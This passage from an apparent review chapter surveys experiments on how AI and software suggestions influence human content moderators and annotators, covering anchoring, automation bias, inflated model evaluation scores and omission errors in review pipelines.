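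Some steps save work by removing context. When fact-checkers rate a post false, a social network's software may apply their rating to identical posts. This works well for a repeated factual claim, but the same picture or word can break a rule in one post and be acceptable in another. Halevy and colleagues give the examples that people may use hateful words to draw attention to hate speech, and that a picture of a bloody body may be acceptable if it shows a birth. A reviewer who judges one copy for a whole group of near-duplicates does not see who posted the others or why.

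Grouping also makes common violations look rare, because a picture posted a thousand times takes up one place in the queue. Reviewers also lose information when software cuts a long video down to the suspicious seconds, because they never see an explanation that comes a minute later.

Moderation experiments often use posts that can be judged with little context. Park and colleagues used only comments that people could understand without the news article they appeared under. The *Venire* team chose a rule that moderators can usually apply without reading much of the thread. These are sensible ways to keep an experiment manageable, but the results may look better than they would with posts whose meaning depends on context.

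### An AI verdict beside the dispute

In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 users of Chinese review and delivery platforms to settle disputes between customers and businesses. Half of them worked alone. The other half also saw a suggestion about which side to support and why. The suggestions were presented as AI-generated, but the researchers had written them based on the verdicts of crowd moderators on Dianping, the review site where the disputes took place. Each participant judged 70 disputes. In most of them, the researchers had altered one detail, for example by adding a threat, an offer of compensation or an appeal to platform rules to one side's statement.

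People working alone leaned towards the business when a statement cited platform rules, made a threat, mentioned compensation, used technical language or was padded out, often even when these features were in the customer's statement. One participant called a customer's threat emotional but a business's threat normal.

The suggestions weakened four of these biases. In disputes that involved a threat, support for the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher among people who saw a suggestion than among those who worked alone. Participants said a list of the points in dispute helped them compare the two arguments instead of being swayed by jargon. Suggestions moved opinion towards customers when they criticised the losing side's case, but made no significant difference when they only praised the winning side's.

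But the suggestions increased the influence of platform rules. When a statement cited the rules, support for the business was 8.3 points higher with a suggestion than without one. An empty web link had no significant effect on people working alone, but it increased support for the business when a suggestion was present. One participant found such links more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although no AI had verified anything. A suggestion could plausibly affect what a reviewer notices by directing attention to the arguments it mentions, and the reviewer may assume that somebody has already checked the rest.

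The paper prints the same test statistic, 4.375, for three different comparisons, and for the empty link that value does not match the stated p-value, so at least one of the figures is a misprint. The suggestions always agreed with the crowd's verdict on the original dispute, so the experiment can show that a suggestion changes how people weigh an argument, but not how often people follow a wrong suggestion.

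### Softened text

Park and colleagues tested changes to the comments themselves. They asked 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had experience as moderators, to keep or delete 100 news comments, half of which were hate speech. One group of 20 read the original text with the target of the comment highlighted and the offensive words underlined, which Park and colleagues describe as standard support for moderators. For a second group, a grey bar hid the target. A third read comments in which a language model had replaced the offensive phrases with milder wording. The last group got both changes but could click to see the original.

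| Text on the screen | Severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | Hateful comments deleted | Normal comments deleted | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with highlighting | 3.94 | 62% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 54% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Offensive words softened | 3.66 | 67% | about 7% | 26.1 |
| Both, original on request | 3.58 | 71% | about 13% | 25.2 |

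The group with both changes deleted the most hate speech, but it also deleted the most harmless comments, and its overall accuracy was 79%, the same as for the group that read the original text. The share of harmless comments deleted can be calculated from the accuracy and recall that Park and colleagues report, because exactly half of the comments were hateful. In signal detection terms, the result looks like a lower threshold for deleting rather than a better ability to recognize hate speech. It may also be due to chance, since the differences in accuracy and recall were not statistically significant and individuals varied widely. Among those who read the original text, one person deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%.

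The evidence for effects on severity and time is firmer. All three groups with altered text rated the hateful comments as less severe, and softened wording added seven or eight minutes to the task. Lower severity ratings matter wherever a platform gives harsher penalties for worse abuse. The lower ratings are not surprising, since some participants judged comments by their wording. One said that the choice of words could decide whether a comment should stay, even if the content was the same. A moderator who works that way is partly judging the model's style when a model has chosen the words.

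The tool did not clearly achieve its main purpose either. Participants in every group felt worse and more tired afterwards, to a similar extent, although three quarters of those who read softened wording said it had helped protect them. A live system might also preserve meaning less well, because in this study two of the researchers hand-picked the three best of the model's paraphrases for each comment.

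### Help for the people who file reports

Software can influence the queue even earlier, when users decide what to report. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested AI help with this task on 450 people in Germany, none of them recruited as moderators. Each person went through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick the right provision of German criminal law. One group got AI help that proposed a single provision and gave a reason, another got AI help that listed arguments for and against several provisions, and a third got no AI help.

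The researchers made the AI's help wrong for one of the two illegal posts. When the help was wrong, 46% of the people who saw a single proposal chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments for and against. When the help was right, the single proposal did slightly better, at 86.7% compared with 82.0%, but that difference could be chance. It was also faster, with a median of 204 seconds compared with 236. Taken at face value, these percentages imply that arguments for and against produce more correct reports if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven.

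Wrong proposals misled people most when they were close to the right answer, such as incitement to crime in place of hate speech. People who saw arguments for and against were sometimes misled too, because the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger arguments there as well. These comparisons are between two kinds of AI help, so they do not show how many people would have found the right provision without help. Better legal classification did not lead to milder action. When the AI proposed an overly broad provision, most people in both groups asked for a severe measure such as removal.

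### Using software to find disagreement

In these experiments, software gives a person a judgment about a case or changes how the case looks. *Venire* instead uses a model to identify cases that need more than one person. Two earlier studies of large Reddit communities found that moderators disagreed on as many as 23% of the comments they reviewed. Since one moderator normally decides each case, most of these disagreements go unnoticed. *Venire* uses past decisions to predict how each member of a team would vote, and recommends a panel when it predicts disagreement.

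The team first tested this on an existing set of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They treated one rating as the first moderator's decision and drew further ratings for the cases the software sent to a panel. Sending about 30% of cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them did. On a more realistic task, which used a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView and a much smaller training set, about 60% of cases had to go to panels for a similar result.

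The best method was to call a panel when the first person's decision differed from the model's predicted majority. Calling one when the model predicted an even split uncovered more disagreement than picking cases at random, but did little for consistency, because an extra opinion on a divisive comment is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. The team measured consistency as agreement with the majority of raters, so if one moderator noticed something that everyone else missed, that moderator's decision would count as an error.

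Six moderators from other communities then tried the system on real cases from r/ChangeMyView. Most said the predictions affected whether they called a panel but not whether they wanted to remove the comment. Four took a prediction that matched their own view as a reason not to call a panel, which would leave cases in which the moderator and the model make the same mistake without panel review. One moderator said they would probably go along with the model if they were unsure and it seemed certain.

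To limit bias, the interface hides colleagues' votes until a moderator has voted, but it lets the moderator see the model's predictions of how those colleagues will vote. Two of the moderators made a point of deciding before they looked at the predictions.

An earlier approach had people decide in advance where to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues asked 240 crowdworkers to search comments by keyword, see how a toxicity model classified the results, and choose keywords for which the model seemed reliable. The model could then flag only comments that contained at least one of those keywords. These flags were more precise than those the model made on its own. The combination also did better than keyword rules without a model, but only when the model had been trained on comments from the same community.

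Lai and colleagues had a practical reason to care about precision. They had once let a version of their model report comments in a Reddit community, and the moderators asked them to switch it off because of false alarms. But the method doesn't help with comments that contain none of the chosen words, and people tend to search for words they already associate with abuse. A keyword search would probably have missed dangerous dosage advice written in a friendly tone.

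### What platforms disclose

Platforms publish figures on how much of their moderation is automatic, but they are hard to compare. According to Park and colleagues, X said human moderators were involved in 99.75% of its hate speech removals in 2024. The share was about 6% for TikTok's removals in the European Union. These two figures cover different content, places and years. Neither measures how much independent judgment the moderators used, since a removal can count as human even if the moderator only confirmed a verdict already on the screen.

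Average error rates have the same limitation. Readers cannot tell from Meta's comparison of its systems with human reviewers whether the reviewers made more mistakes in some queues than in others. To show this, a platform would have to report reviewers' misses and false alarms separately for queues with many violations and queues with few, and for cases with and without a suggestion.

This subject most lacks evidence from live queues. In the experiments above, the only participants with reported moderating experience were 11 of the 80 who tested HateBuffer and the six who tried *Venire*. None of the experiments followed paid moderators through ordinary shifts, and none varied the share of violations in a moderation queue to see whether thresholds moved. The prevalence effects are well established in the laboratory, and at least one of them affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.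 The size of these effects in content moderation is unknown.

This uncertainty also affects estimates of how many violations the filters missed. Halevy and colleagues point out that a simple count of such posts is a poor measure, because some posts get many more views than others. To estimate from a random sample, people have to label content in which violations are very rare, which is when people in search experiments miss the most.

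Suppose reviewers read all 9,500 unflagged outputs in the painkiller pipeline, 40 of which are harmful. If they miss 30% of the harmful ones, as people did in Wolfe's experiment when targets were rarest, they find 28, and the operator estimates the filter's recall at 85% when it is really 80%. If they also mark 1% of the harmless outputs as harmful, they add about 95 false alarms, and the estimate drops to 57%. A second reading of everything they marked would remove most of the false alarms, but it would not recover the 12 harmful outputs they missed.

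## How a suggested label shifts a reviewer's judgment

The other items in a queue can change a reviewer's verdict on a borderline case, and so can a label that a model has already attached to it. Suppose reviewers in the painkiller pipeline rate each answer from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very dangerous). A reviewer working alone would give one answer a 3, but the screen already shows the model's rating of 7. The simplest description of what happens next is a weighted average:

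*J* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wD*.

The rating a reviewer records can be modeled as *J* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wD*, where *I* is the reviewer's independent judgment, *D* is the suggestion, and *w* is the weight the reviewer gives the suggestion. A reviewer with a weight of 0 ignores the suggestion, and one with a weight of 1 copies it. If the independent judgment is 3, the suggestion is 7, and the weight is 0.4, the reviewer records 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6.

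### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually measure *w* by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and then asking for a final estimate. The weight is how far people move toward the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If the first estimate is 3, the advice is 7 and the final estimate is 4.6, the weight is (4.6 − 3)/(7 − 3) = 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets of this kind, covering 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way to the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

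People seem to give AI advice about as much weight as advice from a human expert, or somewhat more. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated weights of 0.65 for an enterprise AI, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert. The margins of error overlap so much that the three may not differ. A second way of calculating the weights gave 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert, so the numbers depend on the method.

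People in these experiments commit to an answer before they see the advice, and they may then defend it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and their first choice was wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the reverse was true. On these tasks, people gave good advice too little weight more often than they gave bad advice too much. A reviewer who sees the suggestion first has no earlier answer to defend, and so may well give it more weight.

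### When following the suggestion makes sense

A high weight is not a mistake in itself. Suppose the reviewer and the model are both unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and that their errors are independent of each other. Write var(*I*) and var(*D*) for the average squared error of each. The average squared error of the recorded rating is then

(1 − *w*)² var(*I*) + *w*² var(*D*),

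which is smallest when

*w* = var(*I*) / (var(*I*) + var(*D*)).

The noisier the reviewer is compared with the model, the more weight the suggestion deserves. If the reviewer's average squared error is 4 and the model's is 1, the best weight is 0.8:

| Weight on the suggestion | Average squared error of the recorded rating |
|---|---|
| 0 (reviewer alone) | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 (best) | 0.8 |
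| 1 (model alone) | 1.0 |

A reviewer who gives this model a weight of 0.4 does better than they would alone but worse than the model would alone. At a weight of 0.8, the reviewer and model together do better than either would alone.

The result depends on both assumptions. If the reviewer's errors and the model's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model's label in this example rises to 1, and the reviewer's own judgment adds nothing.

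A model can also be unbiased on average but badly biased on one kind of case. Suppose it rates friendly dosage advice 1, and a reviewer working alone would correctly rate it 7. If the reviewer gives the model's rating a weight of 0.8, they record 2.2. To avoid this, the reviewer would have to lower the weight for friendly dosage advice in particular, which requires some idea of when the model is wrong. Berger and colleagues concluded that people cannot tell good AI advice from bad well enough.

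### What the record loses

Even when the suggestion makes the recorded rating more accurate, it hides what the reviewer thought. Rearranging the formula gives

*I* = (*J* − *wD*) / (1 − *w*),

so an operator who sees a recorded 4.6 needs both *D* and *w* to work out the independent judgment. The operator can log the suggestion of 7 but cannot see the weight. If it was 0.2, the reviewer would have said 4 alone. If it was 0.4, the answer is 3, and if it was 0.6, the answer is 1. If the reviewer copied the suggestion, no calculation can recover the independent judgment.

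The operator also can't assume that every reviewer gives a suggested label the same weight. Beck and colleagues found that participants who liked AI less accepted fewer of its wrong figures.

A yes-or-no label loses more information than a numeric rating. Suppose reviewers click "harmful" whenever they arrive at a rating of 5 or above, the model suggests 9, and they again give its suggestion a weight of 0.4. A reviewer who would have said 3 alone arrives at 5.4, and one who would have said 8 arrives at 8.4. Both click "harmful", although the first would have clicked "harmless" without the suggestion.

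Independent answers are useful partly because they can be combined later. Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with having a person and the AI answer separately. When the two disagreed, a second person, also without advice, settled the case. The method with separate answers was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, though 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person.

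A comparison group that works without suggestions shows how people judge independently on average, but not what a particular person who saw a suggestion would have said without it.

### An experiment with a control group

Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara made this comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. They mainly used 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators could attach any of 20 labels to an excerpt, such as "Employers" for someone whose workplace influenced a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label entered the final record if at least three of them chose it.

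A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen, in one of three forms:

- a list under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- highlighting on the answer options themselves.

The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also chosen:

| Annotators choosing the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
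|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

People agreed most in their choices when options were highlighted. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found the suggestions.

Majority voting makes the change look larger than the shift in any one annotator's choices. If five annotators decided independently and each one's chance of choosing the model's suggested label rose from 45% to 70%, the chance that a majority would choose it would rise from 41% to 84%. A moderate effect on individuals can therefore roughly double how often the majority's label matches the model's.

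The annotators still seem to have been reading. About 12% failed questions that checked whether they understood the task, with no significant difference between the groups. People with GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 in the control group, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They nevertheless felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community's concerns better.

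By contrast, *AnnoABSA* (2026) found that suggestions cut the average labelling time from about 35 seconds per example to 24, though the test used only eight pairs of measurements. The paper describes a tool for labelling opinions about particular aspects of something, such as a restaurant's service.

Suggestions also changed what the New York conversations appeared to be about. The control group labeled four of the 200 excerpts as mentioning data or research as a reason for a health decision, making it the rarest of three personal motives. People who saw GPT-4's list applied that label to 19 excerpts, the same number as for the wish to get back to normal. A health department that relied on the second set of labels might put more effort into publishing statistics than what residents said would justify.

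Annotators may have been right to follow GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4 may have noticed mentions of data that unaided annotators overlooked, or it may have used a broader definition of data. Agreement among unaided crowdworkers was only low or moderate, so their majority vote is an unreliable measure of accuracy. The experiment is strong evidence that suggestions change labels, but it does not establish over-reliance, because nobody knows which labels were correct.

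### A better score for the same model

The most serious consequence concerns tests of the model itself. Researchers often score a classifier with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1, and a classifier with low precision or low recall has a low F1. The filter in the painkiller pipeline has a precision of 32% and a recall of 80%, which gives it an F1 of 0.46.

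Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the control group's majority vote, and the average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47. When they scored the same GPT-4 labels against the majority vote of people who had seen those labels as a list, the average rose to 0.79. Llama, an open model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The scores rose because the reference labels had moved towards the models' answers, not because the models had improved. A team that saw only the 0.79 might hand the task over to the model, when a score of 0.47 would probably have led it to keep people on the task.

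The inflation varied by topic. For excerpts about health education by community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 against independent labels to 0.76 against assisted ones, the largest rise of all. For excerpts about life after the pandemic, it was 0.81 against both. A low score against independent labels is a warning that people and the model understand a label differently, and for health education the assisted labels would have removed most of that warning.

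Researchers had seen the same problem in older software. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Their annotators were five students with two months of training and five months of practice. For each of 360 sentences, one student annotated the grammar from scratch and a second corrected the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG, without knowing where it came from. This gave three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. The scores below are the percentage of words that each parser linked to the right word with the right grammatical relation:

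| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels people made from scratch, but each beat the other by three or four points when people had built the labels from its own output. A company that compares its model with a competitor's on labels its own model suggested would get this advantage even without intending to cheat. Both parsers also scored higher on labels built from the other's output than on those made from scratch, because they shared some tendencies that the students did not correct. Something similar could happen with language models. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, its F1 was 0.62, higher than either model scored against unaided people.

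### Good and bad suggestions, strong and weak annotators

Correcting a machine's output became standard practice in language research in the early 1990s. The team behind the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammar labels, reported in 1993 that labelling parts of speech by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's labels and produced about 50% more errors.

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, asked how this depends on the program and the person. They had two annotators label the parts of speech in 50 sentences by hand, then correct a program's labels for the same sentences later. Half of the sentences came with labels from a program that was 96.4% accurate, and half with labels from one that was 81.6% accurate. The table shows the annotators' own accuracy:

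| | By hand | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker annotator, good program | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker annotator, poor program | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Stronger annotator, good program | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Stronger annotator, poor program | 98.1% | 95.8% |

The weighting model predicts most of these results. The weaker annotator's own judgments were noisier, so good suggestions helped more. The model also predicts that the stronger annotator would give the poor program almost no weight, but that annotator let through mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they concentrated harder when working by hand, although they also felt that working by hand made oversights more likely.

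With the good program's suggestions, the stronger annotator made fewer scattered mistakes and more systematic ones, such as marking past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program also tended to make. That annotator's accuracy hardly changed, but a model trained on the labels would be more likely to learn the repeated mistake than a few scattered ones.

People corrected the poor program's labels about as fast as the good program's, so their speed did not reveal the problem. However, the experiment was small, with two people and 25 sentences per comparison, and both people had already labelled those sentences once. Every word must get a part-of-speech label, so the task also lacked a difficulty found in many review tasks, where a program can omit a label.

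Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found little harm from a more accurate parser. Four annotators worked out the grammar of Czech sentences, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting the parser's output. They were 94.5% accurate from scratch and 95.0% with the parser, a difference within the margin of error. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. Annotators also agreed with each other more when they started from the parser's output. Mikulová and colleagues attribute this to the parser's influence on the annotators' judgments.

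Automatic checks for rule violations and another person's analysis of the sentence's meaning together improved annotators' accuracy more than the parser's suggestions did. With both aids, annotators were 96.8% accurate when working from scratch and 96.6% accurate when using the parser.

### Who decides what is correct

The studies also disagree because they measured quality differently. Mikulová and colleagues compared four versions of every text, two of which annotators had made from scratch, and the people who set the guidelines resolved the differences. If both annotators who saw the parser's output accepted one of its mistakes, the comparison would still reveal it if either of the others had the right answer. Only errors that all four made would go unnoticed. That makes the finding of equal quality fairly credible, although four annotators are too few to show how a larger workforce would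 behave.

Berzak and colleagues asked a fifth student to choose between the competing versions without knowing their source. These judges preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. The preference was much stronger, at 74% to 85%, when a student had approved an answer that only one parser gave. It was only 52% to 58% when both parsers gave the same answer and the human-based version differed. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from answers peculiar to one parser. The comparison somewhat favours the human-based version, because two people had worked on it and only one on each of the others.

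### Subjective tasks and experts

Evidence is mixed on whether anchoring is mainly a problem for tasks without clear answers, where a reviewer can easily be persuaded by a plausible label. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark events in surveillance-style videos and label them, including as normal or abnormal. With a model's suggestions, people worked 23% faster and agreed more with each other, but the variety of labels they used changed only slightly. The researchers think people used the suggestions mainly as a starting point for marking when events began and ended. If so, reviewers can rely heavily on one part of a suggestion and only a little on another. This was a pilot study, and it does not rule out a subtler influence on the labels.

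Experts also resisted suggestions better than Schroeder's crowdworkers did. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) had five experts in medicine and four in teaching read students' explanations of how they had diagnosed a patient's illness or a pupil's behavioural problem. The experts marked steps in the reasoning, such as forming a hypothesis. Three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts saw suggestions from a mediocre model, with an F1 of 0.63 in medicine and 0.55 in teaching, and the others saw no suggestions.

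Experts who saw the model's suggestions accepted a little over half of them. They agreed with the model more than experts without suggestions did, by about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Schulz and colleagues called this bias negligible, because an expert with suggestions and an expert without agreed about as well as two experts without. Suggestions seemed to save time. Compared with earlier rounds in which nobody had suggestions, the medical experts who had them sped up by 35% and those who didn't by 21%. Among the teaching experts, the figures were 20% and 11%.

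Three differences could explain why the suggestions influenced Schulz's annotators so much less than those in Schroeder's experiment. Schulz's annotators were specialists who had already labelled many such texts without help, so they had settled views. The researchers told them to accept a suggestion only if it matched what they would have marked anyway. The suggestions were also often visibly wrong, and the annotators rejected many because they began or ended in the wrong place. Since all of these differed at once, we cannot tell from the two studies how much each one matters. Expertise alone does not reliably protect against the influence of suggestions, as the stronger annotator in Fort and Sagot's experiment showed.

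When Schulz and colleagues took the suggestions away, the extra agreement with the model fell to 0.02 in teaching. In medicine it was still 0.07, and it was 0.04 after another round with suggestions and a second withdrawal. With so few experts, the difference between the two fields could be due to chance. If the effect in medicine is real, though, reviewers may have learned to label somewhat as the model does, so switching off the suggestions for a day would not give an operator fully independent judgments.

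## Which machine errors reviewers catch and which omissions they leave

Reviewers checking a model's work usually have to do more than agree or disagree with one label. Suppose the chatbot's painkiller answer also says it is fine to drink alcohol with the tablets. The model has put the note "harmful: legal advice" on the sentence about doubling the dose and "harmful: medical advice" on a harmless sentence about taking the tablets with food, but no note on the sentence about alcohol.

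The reviewer now has to reject the note about food, replace "legal" with "medical" in the note about the dose, and add a note about alcohol. To reject a note, the reviewer reads it and the sentence it belongs to. Replacing one also requires knowing the right answer or where to find it. To add the missing note, the reviewer has to search every sentence the model left unmarked, with some idea of what could be wrong. This search takes longer when the source is longer, even if the model suggested nothing, while the time needed to inspect suggestions grows with their number.

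A log of corrections may reveal little about how thoroughly reviewers searched for what the software missed. *OpenVeil* (2026) describes software that finds people in video footage so that researchers can obscure them before release. The software proposed 6,362 boxes. Human reviewers kept 4,599 of them, removed 1,763 and added 18, almost a hundred removals for every addition. Either the software rarely missed a person, or the reviewers rarely looked outside the boxes. The median time per frame was 0.6 seconds, which makes the second explanation worth considering. But only one of 300 randomly sampled training frames labelled as empty contained a person, which supports the first.

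### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists studying cockpits and control rooms described these failures long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated direction without checking it or despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a review pipeline, reviewers who make commission errors undercorrect the machine's mistakes, and those who make omission errors leave gaps in the record.

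In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong direction on another six events, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly 88.7 times out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it, because it helped them with the remaining 88 events.

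In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues found the same pattern among 120 medical students. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, and each patient's list contained one medicine dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct alerts for some patients and no alerts for others. For the rest, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

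| Student's mistake | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students had been told to double-check the alerts, and the software included a drug reference. Because the missing alert always came with a false one, some students may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the false alarm. The experiment therefore cannot show how much harm a missing alert does by itself.

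People may make these errors because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it and discount it. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about which aircraft engine had failed, and told them how reliable each source was. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer or the gauges, and usually went with whichever was more reliable. That suggests the students in the simulator had often not looked at the gauges. But Lyell and colleagues cite other studies in which some people viewed all the necessary information and still followed the wrong advice.

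In another simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong directions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with each direction made a significant difference to either error. A person who remembers a warning about automation can check a direction on the screen, but when the aid misses an event, there is no direction to check or to label "Verify".

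### Planted errors in emissions figures

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues shows how well people reject wrong suggestions of different kinds. Its 2,784 participants, crowdworkers in the United States, each checked ten figures. The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, meaning that the researchers randomly varied three conditions with two versions each, which made eight groups:

- Participants who rejected a figure either had to type in the right one or did not.
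- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants either had no bonus or could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, by being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four came with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

Participants caught 82% of errors in which the digits were garbled and about 77% of errors in which the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules, such as the rule that a figure had to cover the whole company. These rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

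Participants had trouble with the third kind at least partly because they didn't know the subject. In one table, the AI's suggested figure was right, but participants could confirm it only if they knew the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Just 21% accepted the figure, although deferring to the AI would have given them the right answer.

The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it could not measure how much over-reliance added. There were so few wrong figures that the differences between the kinds of error may also reflect the particular tables. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so an operator could not have found the errors from how long participants hesitated.

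### Effort, pay and attitudes

When participants had to type in the right figure to reject the AI's, they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. The extra work seems to have raised their threshold for rejecting a figure. They were slightly more accurate in a simple comparison (68% versus 66%), but a regression that also accounted for their characteristics and the time they spent found no difference in accuracy.

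When most suggestions are right, reviewers who avoid needless rejections can raise average accuracy while letting more of the machine's mistakes through. An operator who mainly wants to catch those mistakes should make rejection easy. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones they reject, much as the SAM 3 project sent difficult images to separate people for redrawing.

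The bonus had no clear effect. It was small, and only a tenth of participants could win it, so a larger one might have worked. But paying people more would not have taught them the accounting rules. Starting with three wrong figures also made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. This may be because people who don't notice early errors have no reason to become suspicious.

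Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 participants completed a six-question survey about AI and automation. The sceptics accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. They were still more accurate overall, but more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject. With a model that is usually right, the sceptics' advantage in accuracy could shrink or disappear, though they would probably still catch more errors. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

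Similarly, the students in Skitka's experiment who thought the aid gave more bad directions followed fewer of them. Neither correlation proves that scepticism improves checking. The students gave their estimates afterwards, so noticing the aid's mistakes may have made them sceptical.

A randomised experiment shows that the source of a suggestion can matter even when the mistake is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, telling some that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers only had to count to see that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

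When the fair mark was 8 and teachers thought a colleague had proposed a 5, they were off by about 1.4 points on average. When they thought an AI had proposed it, they were off by a further 0.3 points, or 22% more. When the fair mark was 2, teachers were off by almost two points on average, with no significant difference between marks attributed to a colleague and those attributed to an AI. Goulas and colleagues found the extra deference to harsh AI marks most clearly among teachers who were under 51 or confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups were uncertain. Familiarity with technology therefore seems a poor way to select reviewers.

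Making people answerable for their decisions may not help much either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots used to highly automated cockpits did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. When describing their decisions, pilots in the study also tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there.

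### When clinicians look for a better label

Before replacing a wrong suggestion, a reviewer must decide whether to search for a better one. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this decision with 18 clinicians, 14 of them third- or fourth-year medical students. The software was much simpler than current language models, so the experiment is useful mainly for what it shows about reviewers.

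The clinicians marked each medical term in hospital notes and matched it to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a standard vocabulary. The notes were full of shorthand such as "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

In the first stage, clinicians found the terms themselves. Five then had to search the vocabulary for each concept. Six saw a list of ten recommended labels and could search for others. Seven saw a version of the list from which the researchers had removed the right label for a quarter of the terms that did not exactly match a vocabulary entry.

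Clinicians who were given recommended labels learned when to distrust them. They searched further only 17% of the time when the right label was on the list. For terms the ordinary software could not handle, they searched 82% to 85% of the time and did about as well as clinicians who had no recommendations.

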